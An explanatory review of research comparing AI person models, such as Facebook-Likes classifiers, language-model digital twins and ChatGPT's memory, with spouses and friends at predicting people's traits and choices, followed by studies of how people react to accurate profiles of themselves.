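# How people respond when an AI system predicts them better than their friends and family do

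## Models of people, intimates, and how responses are measured

Some AI systems predict some of a person's traits, tastes or choices better than the person's friends, relatives or spouse do. Research on how people respond compares intimates with person models. An intimate is a spouse, partner, relative or close friend who knows the person from shared life. A person model is whatever an AI system uses to predict one individual, such as a set of trait scores, a taste profile or a page of stored notes. Researchers ask whether people believe the model's predictions, act on them, and come to rely less on their intimates.

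In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026), a general practitioner in Melbourne, describes asking an AI assistant about a child's rash. The assistant answered, then asked whether the child was one of his patients or one of his grandchildren. He does have grandchildren. Some months earlier, ChatGPT had shown him a summary of his year, covering 909 conversations. Its three themes were the AI tools he builds for general practitioners, his work on planetary health, and the creative things he does with his family. "It was accurate. Uncomfortably so," he writes. It bothered him that he had accepted it without question.

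The summary was optional and, according to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, available only to people who had switched on ChatGPT's memory and used the chatbot more than a minimum amount, so it had plenty to work from. Blashki's account is good evidence that a machine's description can feel accurate. It gives no evidence about whether his family would have done worse, because nobody asked them to name three themes of his year.

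### Kinds of person model

The simplest person model is a classifier trained on likes. Its makers collect the pages that many people have liked on a social network, along with each person's answers to a questionnaire. The program learns which likes go with which answers, then uses those patterns to predict the answers of someone whose answers it was not given. Likes are one part of a digital footprint, the record a person leaves by using digital services. A recommender uses a similar footprint (purchases, ratings, what someone watched to the end), but it ranks films or products and may contain no readable description of the person.

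Other models of people start from a person's words. *From direct scoring to cue integration* sorts them by how they represent text. Dictionary methods count words in categories with a psychological meaning. Embedding methods turn a passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can summarize a text and score it directly. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o two years of Facebook posts by each of 1,214 Italian users and had the models estimate each user's personality.

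*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as a model built from one person's real responses, whose task is to answer new questions as that person would. The source data can be a handful of demographic facts or hundreds of survey answers, but no set of answers captures a whole person, so every twin is a "lossy representation". A twin can be simple to build. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), it consists of a standing instruction telling a language model to "think, react, and answer survey/interview questions as that human would", followed by the participant's interview and survey answers.

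Digital twins predict people's answers better when the new questions resemble the ones used to build them. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins were built from participants' answers to questions about themselves. On a new questionnaire, the twins' answers correlated reliably with the participants' answers on 35 of 38 items about the participant, but on only 11 of 16 items about the organization the participant worked for.

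The person model that most people now encounter is an assistant with memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. From April 2024 it kept a list of saved notes, which it mostly wrote when given a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". From April 2025 it also drew on past conversations, through a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. A new version, which began to roll out in mid-2026, keeps a picture of the user and updates it over time, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. Users can read and correct a summary of this picture. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details and that the memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, so a user who finds the summary accurate has judged only part of the model.

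### Stored facts and inferences

A person model contains both records of what the person said or did and conclusions drawn from those records. The assistant needed only a stored fact to ask Blashki about his grandchildren, but identifying the three themes of his year required judging what 909 conversations were mostly about.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. They had a language model rate how well the user's own words supported each entry. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user had typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and the stored entry read "User likes Nirvana." That is a fair guess, but the user may have been choosing music for someone else. About half of the entries (52%) recorded something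 psychological, most often a wish or a goal.

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* separates saved memories, which it describes as requested by users, from insights that the system gathers from past chats. But Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of the saved entries. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found that more than 95% of entries were unrequested among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams detected requests by searching for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed a few that users worded differently, though hardly enough to change the findings.

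Zaman and Hoque also report that memory tends to record a passing symptom as a lasting diagnostic trait. A spouse who was home that week would know, for example, that it was only a cold. Both audits examined only the log of saved notes, however, not the profile that ChatGPT now builds in the background.

### Traits, self-report and correlation

Most comparisons between models and intimates concern personality, which *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) defines as "enduring individual differences in characteristic patterns of thinking, feeling and behaving". The most widely accepted description uses five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood). Each trait is a scale, and everyone falls somewhere on it.

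Psychologists usually measure that position by self-report. The person rates a list of statements about themselves, and the answers add up to a score for each trait. The list can have as few as ten items, as in the study by Marengo and colleagues, or as many as sixty. When researchers ask who judges a person best, they mostly use the self-report criterion, which means they treat the person's own answers as the truth and score every other judge against them.

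The usual score is the correlation, r. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two sets of ratings are unrelated and 1 means that they line up perfectly. An r of 0.3 is easier to picture as a bet. If a judge places someone in the more extraverted half of a group, that person's own answers will place them in the same half about 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. At 0.5 the figure is about 67%. (Both figures assume that the ratings follow the usual bell curve.)

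Self-other agreement is the correlation between people's ratings of themselves and another judge's ratings of them. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Facebook friends of 68 people filled in a ten-item questionnaire about them, and agreement averaged 0.304 across the five traits. With so few people, a single correlation of 0.3 could reflect a true value from about 0.1 to 0.5. Facebook friends also include acquaintances, so the figure does not show how closely a husband or wife would agree with their spouse's self-ratings.

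A correlation hides some errors. If a model rated everybody one point too extraverted, its r would not change. Marengo and colleagues found that their models overestimated extraversion and underestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness. A fairly high r can also come mostly from people near the average. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues had four language models fill in a sixty-item questionnaire as particular users, based on those users' posts. For people at the extremes of a trait, the models often gave answers close to the middle. These were older models, including GPT-4, and newer ones may do better. Still, an unusual person might reasonably doubt an accuracy figure that averages over everyone.

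Using self-reports as the criterion also limits what a study can show. A judge that matched a person's own answers perfectly would reveal only what the person already says about themselves. To show that a model judges someone more accurately than they judge themselves, a researcher needs to check both judgments against an outside fact, such as later behaviour or a medical record. A few studies have begun to collect such facts. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), language models rated people's personality from their streams of thought and video diaries. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, those ratings also predicted stress, social behaviour and whether someone had a mental health diagnosis.

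### How far advice moves people

For responses, the most common measure is the weight of advice. A person makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final answer. The weight is the share of the distance to the advice that the person travelled:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a reader guesses that she will give a novel 40 points out of 100. A recommender predicts 60, and she revises her guess to 48. She moved 8 of a possible 20 points, so the weight is 8/20 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully.

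The formula breaks down when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, this happened in 0.67% of cases, which the researchers dropped. In another 2.67%, people overshot the advice or moved away from it, and the researchers followed the common practice of resetting those weights to the nearer of 0 or 1. Some researchers, as in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, use absolute distances instead. These practices matter little for estimates of flight distances, but they are poorly suited to predictions about oneself, where a person might do the opposite of what a machine predicted in order to feel free, a response psychologists call reactance. If our reader had answered the recommender by dropping to 32, the plain formula would give −0.4. Resetting the weight would record 0, and using absolute distances would record 0.4,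 the same as if she had moved that far toward the prediction.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Of the factors examined, only information about the advisor had an independent effect.

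The weight of advice measures deference, the behaviour of letting another judgement replace or move one's own. Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system is able and willing to serve one well, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. A person may trust an assistant but never need its advice, or follow its advice out of laziness without trusting it.

### Better than your partner

The idea that machines will know us better than our partners do predates chatbots with memory. Its best-known version comes from a 2014 interview in the British newspaper the Observer with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who was then a director of engineering at Google. According to the interview, Google will have read every email and document you have written and "will know you better than your intimate partner does", perhaps better than you know yourself. Writers usually quote these words as Kurzweil's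 own, but HuffPost presents them as the Observer's summary of what he believes. Kurzweil is more modest when quoted directly. In TechRadar's *Google, Ray Kurzweil developing 'ambitious' intelligent A.I. search tech*, he says that a future search engine "will know the specific questions and concerns you have".

The historian Yuval Noah Harari took the claim to a much larger audience. In *Big data, Google and the end of free will* (2016), he wrote that important medical decisions already rest on "computers who know you better than you know yourself". His example was the actress Angelina Jolie, who acted on the result of a genetic test. This is weak support for the wider claim, because a genetic test measures something a husband could not see and does not model anyone's tastes or character. Harari's book *Homo Deus* draws on a study of Facebook Likes. In the passage reproduced in Patheos' *A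 Brief History of Tomorrow* (2017), he concludes that with 300 Likes an algorithm "can predict your opinions and desires better than your husband or wife". The algorithm had predicted answers to a personality questionnaire, which cover much less than opinions and desires.

This research conflates two comparisons, whether a model predicts a person better than their partner does and whether it predicts them better than they do themselves. Studies that use self-report as the criterion can test only the first. Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, rejects the second comparison altogether, arguing that self-understanding is a different kind of thing from prediction.

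Harari also argues, in Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, that algorithms need only be better than people on average. He expects people to notice from experience that the recommendations are good, follow them, and in time lose the ability to decide alone, as drivers who rely on Google Maps lose their sense of the city. Each of these steps needs separate evidence.

### Being predicted better and believing it

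The first of those links joins actual and perceived superiority, which are easy to confuse. A model is actually superior when its predictions of a person are more accurate than an intimate's on a stated task, by a stated criterion. Perceived superiority is the person's belief that the model's predictions are more accurate. Perceived accuracy is weaker than either, since it means only that a description seems to fit. Blashki reports perceived accuracy, but he never says that ChatGPT described him better than his wife or a colleague would.

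Fact and belief can combine in four ways. The examples are invented, though the Nirvana request and the misfiled symptom are modeled on the audits of ChatGPT's memory.

| | The person believes that the model predicts them better | The person does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model does predict them better** | A recommender forecasts a man's film ratings more closely than his partner can, and he lets it choose what they watch. | A classifier's scores match a woman's questionnaire answers more closely than her husband's ratings do. She is sure that he knows her better. |
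| **The model does not predict them better** | An assistant has stored a week's insomnia as a chronic condition. Its user, impressed by all that it remembers, takes its word over that of a sister who knows the cause. | A man once asked for bands like Nirvana on behalf of his nephew. The assistant keeps suggesting grunge, and he asks a friend for music instead. |

The woman in the top right may be showing algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm's is at least as good. She may also mean something by "knows me" that no questionnaire covers. The user in the bottom left is in the most danger, and to that user the position feels the same as the top left.

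Changing whether a system predicts someone better than their friends and family do (the rows) takes better data or a better model, but a label can be enough to change whether the person believes it does (the columns), as the advisor descriptions in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis suggest. Telling participants that the advice they receive comes from a highly accurate algorithm therefore tests the effect of that belief, whether or not the algorithm is accurate. A study that compares a model's predictions with those of spouses, but never shows anyone the result, tests only whether the model predicts better.

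## What it takes for a model to outperform friends and family

The claim that a model outperforms someone's friends means little unless the reader knows what the judges predicted, what criterion their predictions were checked against, which friends took part and what information each judge had. Researchers have compared how well judges predict a person's personality scores, which jokes the person will find funny and which medical treatment the person would want, and a judge that is more accurate on one of these can be less accurate on another. Strictly, the claim is that a model's predictions match a stated criterion more closely than those of friends and family when both predict the same thing about the same people.

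### Facebook Likes

The best-known evidence comes from Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, which used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from a program trained on Facebook Likes correlated 0.56 with the volunteers' self-ratings, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their Facebook friends.

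According to Stanford University (2015), where Kosinski worked, the program needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a relative and 300 to beat a spouse. These thresholds come from comparing the program's accuracy with the average accuracy of each kind of judge in an earlier meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies. The spouses were therefore not married to the volunteers whose Likes the program used, a limitation that also applies to Harari's line about 300 Likes. The average volunteer also had only about 227 Likes, fewer than the 300 the program needed to beat the average spouse.

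The friends worked under a handicap too. Volunteers answered 100 items about themselves, but friends answered only 10 about them, or two per trait. Ratings from so few items contain more noise, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The usual correction relies on the reliability of a set of ratings, which is the share of the differences between scores that would appear again if the judges repeated the exercise:

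correlation with a better form = observed correlation × √(reliability of the better form / reliability of the present form)

If the friends' short ratings had a reliability of 0.7 and a full-length form would have had 0.9, the longer form would have raised their correlation from 0.49 to 0.49 × √(0.9/0.7), or about 0.56. The program would then have had no lead. Both reliabilities are hypothetical but plausible, and the calculation assumes that nobody had already corrected the 0.49 for the short form.

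Even without any correction, the lead is small. Pick two volunteers at random and ask a judge which of them rates herself as more extraverted. Subtract one woman's self-rating from the other's, and do the same with the judge's two ratings. If the ratings follow the bell curve, so do these differences, and the correlation between them is still r. The judge ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign, and the chance of that is

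1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 68.9% for the program's r of 0.56 and 66.3% for the friends' r of 0.49. In a thousand such pairs, the program would get about 26 more right than the friends.

In Hogan Assessments' *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, one of the paper's peer reviewers says that the program correctly guesses whether someone is above the median on a trait 78% of the time, and friends 74.5%. These figures match a simpler formula, 1/2 + r/2, which suits judgements made only as "above" or "below". For ratings on a scale that follow the bell curve, the chances of guessing the right half are about 69% and 66%. These lower figures support more strongly the reviewer's conclusion that the difference is real but easy to oversell.

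The same reviewer points out a result that most news coverage missed. Friends' ratings still correlated 0.42 with self-ratings after the researchers controlled for the program's predictions, and the program's predictions still correlated 0.38 after they controlled for the friends' ratings. Friends and Likes therefore captured largely different parts of how people describe themselves, so using both would give the best guess. These figures also seem inconsistent with the headline result. Within a single group of people, the judge with the higher correlation before this adjustment should also have the higher one after it. The figures probably come from a different subset of volunteers or a different calculation, in which friends did slightly better than the program.

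### Language models as judges

Language models can judge personality from a person's writing without training on thousands of questionnaires. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated personality from Facebook status updates without any scored examples. Their estimates correlated 0.29 on average with self-ratings, about as well as those of earlier programs that had learned from scored examples. In the 2015 study, friends' judgments correlated 0.49 with self-ratings.

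Marengo and colleagues obtained weaker results from Italian Facebook users in 2018, most of them under 26. They averaged two models' estimates over two years of posts, and the correlations with self-ratings ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. The models had little text to work with, about 35 posts per person in the last year. The questionnaire was also unreliable, with only two items per trait and reliabilities from 0.32 for agreeableness to 0.70 for extraversion. The standard correction for this, dividing each correlation by the square root of the trait's reliability, raises the average from 0.25 to 0.36. The corrected figure is probably too high, because the two items in very short questionnaires tend to cover different sides of a trait, and such items agree poorly with each other even when both are sound.

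The two models agreed with each other much more than either agreed with the users. The models' estimates correlated at 0.58 to 0.83, depending on the trait. Youyou and colleagues had treated high agreement among computer judges as an advantage, but two models that process the same posts in the same way can easily make the same mistakes.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, which Aidan Wright and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in March 2026. More than 160 people either recorded their passing thoughts or kept short daily video diaries. Seven commercial language models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, used their words to answer a personality questionnaire as each speaker would. The models' scores matched the speakers' self-ratings as well as or better than established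 benchmarks did. The benchmarks were ratings by people who know the person, brief surveys that people answer several times during an ordinary day, and programs that researchers had built for the task. The average of all seven models' scores matched best, as one would expect if the models make partly different mistakes.

The University of Michigan announced that the models could predict personality "as or even more accurately than those closest to you", but the study collected no ratings from the speakers' partners or friends. The same press release later acknowledges that the study did not compare the models with judgements from friends or family.

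*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (2026) tested how well language models rate symptoms of mental illness. The models scored a few minutes of speech from each person, and their ratings correlated 0.42 on average with the person's own report. The researchers compared this with meta-analyses that found agreement of 0.43 to 0.45 between people and their informants. They concluded that the models matched people's views of themselves as well as close friends, family and skilled clinicians do.

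Published benchmarks for friends and family come from other samples of people. A sample that mixes very anxious people with very calm ones gives every judge a higher correlation than a sample of people who are much alike, so a model can beat a published figure simply because its sample was more varied. The figures also depend on the length of the questionnaire and how well the informants knew the people they rated. With 160 speakers, a measured r of 0.45 could by chance reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.57, a range that runs from somewhat worse than a typical friend to clearly better. The missing comparison would take little work, since it only requires one person close to each speaker to fill in the same questionnaire as the models.

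*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on transcripts of interviews with 518 people, which averaged almost 3,000 words each. GPT-5 mini, given instructions but no scored examples, agreed only weakly and inconsistently with the speakers' self-ratings. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews, together with the speakers' scores, and tested it on the rest. In the better of two training runs, its predictions correlated 0.72 with self-rated conscientiousness and 0.63 with agreeableness. Results for extraversion differed between the two runs, and openness was hard to predict with nearly every method.

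An r of 0.72 is far above what friends usually reach, but it comes from a test group of about 104 people and may reflect differences between groups of participants rather than between individuals. The interviews came from five older studies, whose participants included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after an injury or other traumatic event, and first-year college students. Interviewers also asked the groups different questions. A trained model could learn to recognise firefighters from mentions of night calls and then predict the typical firefighter's score for each of them. If the groups' scores differ enough, that alone would produce a fairly high correlation, even if the model couldn't tell one firefighter from another. Scoring the predictions separately within each group would show whether the model can distinguish between individuals.

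*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* supports the general pattern in a large sample of open-ended answers. Models agreed more closely with self-reports the more they were customized, and uncustomized models did worst. Wright's team, however, got good results from uncustomized models. This may be partly because they averaged seven models, and because their speakers talked about their ordinary days or whatever came to mind, whereas many of Zhu's speakers answered questions about frightening events and how they coped.

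### Predicting the average and predicting the person

The builders of digital twins want more than trait scores, and some published results sound as if they have already succeeded. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) describes how Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated about 1,000 people, partly from two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But a program can score well on this measure with very little information about the person.

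In an invented example, people rate how much they like four things from 0 to 100. The averages are 80 for chocolate, 55 for cilantro, 50 for jazz and 15 for going to the dentist. One woman's ratings are 75, 20, 85 and 10. A program that knows nothing about her and predicts the averages is off by an average of 20 points, so its accuracy is 80%. Its predictions correlate 0.66 with her answers because she, like nearly everyone, prefers chocolate to the dentist. It would make the same predictions for her husband. It misses her love of jazz and hatred of cilantro, which are the sort of thing her friends would mention.

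To learn whether a program can tell people apart, a researcher has to correlate its predictions with the answers across people, one question at a time. The program above predicts 50 for everybody on the jazz question, so it cannot rank them.

For *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 141 answers from each of 124 Americans to build a framework called SCOPE. They gave language models part of each person's answers and had the models predict others. With the full profile, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.667 with a person's answers across questions, higher than either figure in the Facebook study. But the correlation was already 0.448 when GPT-4o had no information about the person, and 0.624 when it had only demographic facts. The share of answers it got exactly right rose from 20.5% with no information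 to 35.1% with demographics and 39.7% with the full profile. Most of the gain therefore came from demographic facts such as age and sex.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used both kinds of measure. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had earlier answered more than 500 questions, and asked GPT-4.1 to answer the new questions as each person would. These covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or to apply for a job. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so guessing 6 for someone who answered 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.83.

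| What the model had about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins scored 0.748, but random answers score 0.629, so 0.748 does not mean that the twins were three-quarters of the way to the real person. The difference in score between twins built from 500 answers and those built from 14 demographic facts is too small to tell from chance. The correlations did improve with the full record, and Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without a gain in accuracy. In their example, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only the demographics predicts 3 for both, while a model with the full record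 predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point each time, but the second puts the two people in the right order.

The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. The twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none clearly improved on GPT-4.1, whose best correlation in any set-up was 0.232. Stronger models released since then may do better.

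Ahn and colleagues also tested how well models predict the ways a person differs from the average. They subtracted the average answer to each question from every participant's answer, which leaves the person's deviation (for our jazz lover, +35 on jazz and −35 on cilantro). In four public datasets, the models' predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variance in these deviations. Giving the average answer of the other participants was more accurate than the model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100, though this baseline had the advantage of using other people's answers to the same questions, which the models had not seen. The models did use some information about the individuals. When the researchers matched each participant's predictions to a different participant in the same study, the predictions explained almost none of the variance.

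Much of the remaining deviation is stable, rather than noise from careless answers or changing moods. One of the datasets had asked 2,058 people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues found that about 61% of the variance in the deviations persisted between the two occasions. Most of that stable part was specific to the question, like a taste for jazz, and did not come from a general habit of answering high or low. The model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it.

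General descriptions seem to be the wrong kind of information for this task. Age, income and a conscientiousness score describe a person overall but barely help predict whether they like cilantro. The model recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance on ten questions about the person's support for particular policies, but only 0.4 on 29 other questions. The record included the person's political leaning, which is relevant to their policy views. Assistants with memory may do better, since one that has stored "hates cilantro" has the information the twins lacked, at least for questions about cilantro.

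Adding more description of the usual kind may make things worse. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya (2026) found that simulated people became less distinct from one another as their descriptions grew more detailed, although they stayed distinct under some combinations of attributes. Training does not reliably help either. In both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare a trained model with the original, the trained one recovered less of what was specific to the person. Zhu's trained model had an easier task, since it predicted the same five scores it was trained on.

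Di Cursi and colleagues likewise warn that a low average error doesn't prove a model can predict individuals. Their models gave middling answers for unusual people. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits. Language models are very good at predicting what is typical. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a specialised network predicted which questionnaire answers tend to go together, and they outperformed the vast majority of laypeople and academic experts. This knowledge about people in general raises any score that rewards a good guess about the average.

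These studies don't show that friends would do better than the twins, because they didn't ask participants' friends to predict the same answers. A wife guessing her husband's view of hiring algorithms may well fall back on what most people think. The twins' correlation of 0.2 for single answers also can't be compared directly with the friends' 0.49 for trait scores. A trait score combines many answers, so random variation in single answers cancels out and every judge's correlation rises. A fair comparison would have the twin and the wife predict answers to the same individual questions.

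### The person's own answers as the standard

Nearly all of these comparisons measure accuracy against people's self-reports. *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* (2026) analysed the life stories of 1,408 adults in their fifties and sixties and used their scores on a 240-item self-report questionnaire as the "ground-truth" labels. A longer questionnaire reduces noise, but it still records people's opinions of themselves. If a man rates himself as patient while his wife, his colleagues and a program that has read his emails all rate him as short-tempered, their ratings count as errors even if he is the one who is mistaken.

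The self-report criterion also favors models over friends. The Likes program learned from thousands of self-ratings, so it could pick up how people with certain tastes describe themselves. If people who Like running pages tend to call themselves disciplined, the program's accuracy score rises when it predicts that they will, whether or not they keep their desks tidy and pay their bills. The friends had no such training and based their ratings on what they had seen.

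The reviewer writing for Hogan Assessments argues that the study connects one way of presenting oneself with another, because people choose what they Like. In the reviewer's reading, the data tie Likes only weakly to reputation, meaning how others see the person. If the researchers had used reputation as the criterion, the comparison would have been lopsided in the friends' favor instead.

People do not always answer the same question the same way twice, so even with self-reports, a model's predictions can be compared with a person's own earlier answers. In the dataset that asked the same questions twice, four weeks apart, deviations in people's earlier answers correlated 0.61 with those in their later ones. The model's predictions of the same deviations correlated about 0.23 with the answers, so people's earlier answers were much better predictors. But people had the advantage of having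 already answered the same questions, and the test measures how well their answers can be predicted, which may differ from what they are like.

Studies of ageing can check both people's self-reports and other people's reports about them against an outside fact. *Participant versus informant reports of changes in social, emotional, and financial functioning* (2026) cites meta-analyses of healthy older adults in which complaints about a person's memory and thinking were more strongly associated with the risk of later mild cognitive impairment when they came from someone close to the person than when they came from the person. Here the people close to them had better information, but a study that used self-report as its criterion would have counted their disagreement with the person as error.

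Youyou and colleagues also found that the program's trait scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' self-ratings. This is the strongest support in their paper for a claim about self-knowledge, but the self-ratings were answers to a personality questionnaire, and the volunteers weren't asked to predict the outcomes themselves. Someone who smokes knows that she smokes, even if her conscientiousness score is a poor guide to it. Likes may also contain information about the outcome itself. If the program treats a Like for a left-wing party as a sign of openness, its openness score will predict political attitudes partly because the score already reflects one.

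Wright and colleagues also found that their models' scores predicted stress, social behaviour and diagnoses, so it is unlikely that the models had only learned to imitate how people fill in questionnaires. This doesn't show whether a friend's ratings would have predicted those outcomes equally well.

A direct test would ask the person, a partner and the model to each state the probability of the same event. Suppose a woman resolves in January to exercise twice a week until the end of March. She gives herself a 90% chance, her partner gives her 40%, and a model with notes on last year's attempts gives her 25%. She stops in February. Scoring each forecast by its squared error (0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible) gives her 0.81, her partner 0.16 and the model 0.06. One resolution proves nothing, but a few hundred people making dozens of such forecasts would show which forecaster is most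 accurate, and for which people and events. This test also allows the person to be outperformed, which is impossible when her own answers are the standard. According to the University of Michigan, researchers do not yet know whether AI could outperform self-reports on the outcomes people care about most, including relationships, health and career success.

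## How people react to a profile that describes them accurately

Someone who reads a profile of herself judges at least three things: whether it is true, whether she is glad it exists, and whether other people may use it. A woman might agree that she worries about money but dislike that her assistant has worked this out. She might still let the assistant take it into account when she plans a holiday, but refuse to let a lender see it.

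### Accurate, creepy and shared anyway

Jeffrey Warshaw, then a psychology graduate student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran an early study of all three judgements with colleagues there and at IBM and Google. In *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?* (2015), they showed people a profile of their personality and values that a program had derived from their social media posts. According to *You Are What You Post*, an article about the study in the newspaper Good Times, there were 18 volunteers, all from one business in the San Francisco Bay Area. The program sorted the words of their Facebook posts or tweets into categories, scored each person on the Big Five personality traits and on five basic values, such as hedonism and openness to change, and ranked the scores against the rest of the population. Each volunteer then read a paragraph about their most defining traits.

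Seventeen of the 18 volunteers agreed that the algorithm had captured their personality well. The researchers then asked whether they would share their profiles in several imaginary situations. Thirteen of 14 said they would in return for recommendations of local events, and 10 of 17 said they would in a mock job application. Just over half chose to post the profile on their real social media accounts.

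The volunteers found the profiles creepily accurate and disliked sharing them in many situations, yet most of them shared, which the researchers call a paradox. They assumed that companies would use their data whatever they chose, so refusing seemed pointless. They also thought that refusing would look suspicious. "If they know you decline, that's more of a red flag to them," one volunteer said.

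This second pressure is known as the unraveling effect. Suppose that ten job applicants each have a profile, and the one with the most flattering profile attaches it to her application. The employer now guesses that the other nine profiles are worse than hers, so the applicant with the second-best profile gains by attaching his too, and so on. In the end only the person with the worst profile has no reason to share, and the employer can correctly infer why that profile is missing. The pressure had limits among Warshaw's volunteers. They shared less for a job application, where refusing would look worst, than for event tips, because they feared that an employer would prejudge them. Still, because people share under pressure, their sharing is poor evidence that they welcome a profile.

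The volunteers also felt unqualified to make major changes to their profiles because they trusted the algorithm as an expert. They deferred to the program's description of them rather than using their own self-reports to judge its accuracy.

### Conclusions drawn from a person's own chats

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a language model could infer from their conversations. The researchers' tool took up to 100 of a person's most recent chats and up to four of the person's messages from each. A small model listed the facts in those messages, and a stronger model drew inferences from the facts and estimated how sensitive each inference was. For example, it might infer that a software engineer at Google earns $180,000 to $250,000.

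The tool sorted the inferences into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals. In each category, participants picked the inference that stood out to them, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. Each participant rated twelve inferences, except one who rated eleven, for a total of 215.

Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences (77.2%) as accurate, and their average comfort was 3.97 out of 5. When asked afterwards how they felt about what they had seen, they rated "interested" 4.33 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.67 for "upset" and 1.72 for "afraid". One participant compared the tool to a journal that showed patterns they had missed. Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. A description of one woman's perseverance through a period of caregiving and heavy coursework brought the struggles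 back, and she was startled by how much she had told OpenAI.

People were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. The 23 inferences of this kind had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. Surprise made people ask how the system could have reached its conclusion. One participant did not dispute the tool's description of her as possibly socially isolated, but she had not expected anyone to be able to work that out from her chats.

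Monteiro and colleagues trace the discomfort to two sources. The first is misrepresentation, where people do not recognize themselves. The tool took a detail from a job advertisement that one participant had pasted into a chat and treated it as a fact about the participant. It gave another the wrong name and treated a third person's single request as a habit. The second is misalignment with expected use, where an inference is correct but the person wants it hidden or sees no reason for the system to know it. Participants rated 23 of the 166 accurate inferences (13.9%) as not useful for the system to know. Some used ChatGPT for work and did not want it to keep track of their families. Others saw no use for the knowledge or found the subject too sensitive, as did a participant whose legal records touched on gender identity.

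Participants were uncomfortable much more often with inferences they considered wrong than with those they considered right. Leaving out about 15 inferences with a neutral accuracy rating, they considered about 34 inaccurate and were uncomfortable with 22 of these (about 65%), compared with 15 of the 166 they considered accurate (9%). It is unclear whether the inaccuracy caused the discomfort, since people who dislike a description may be quicker to call it wrong.

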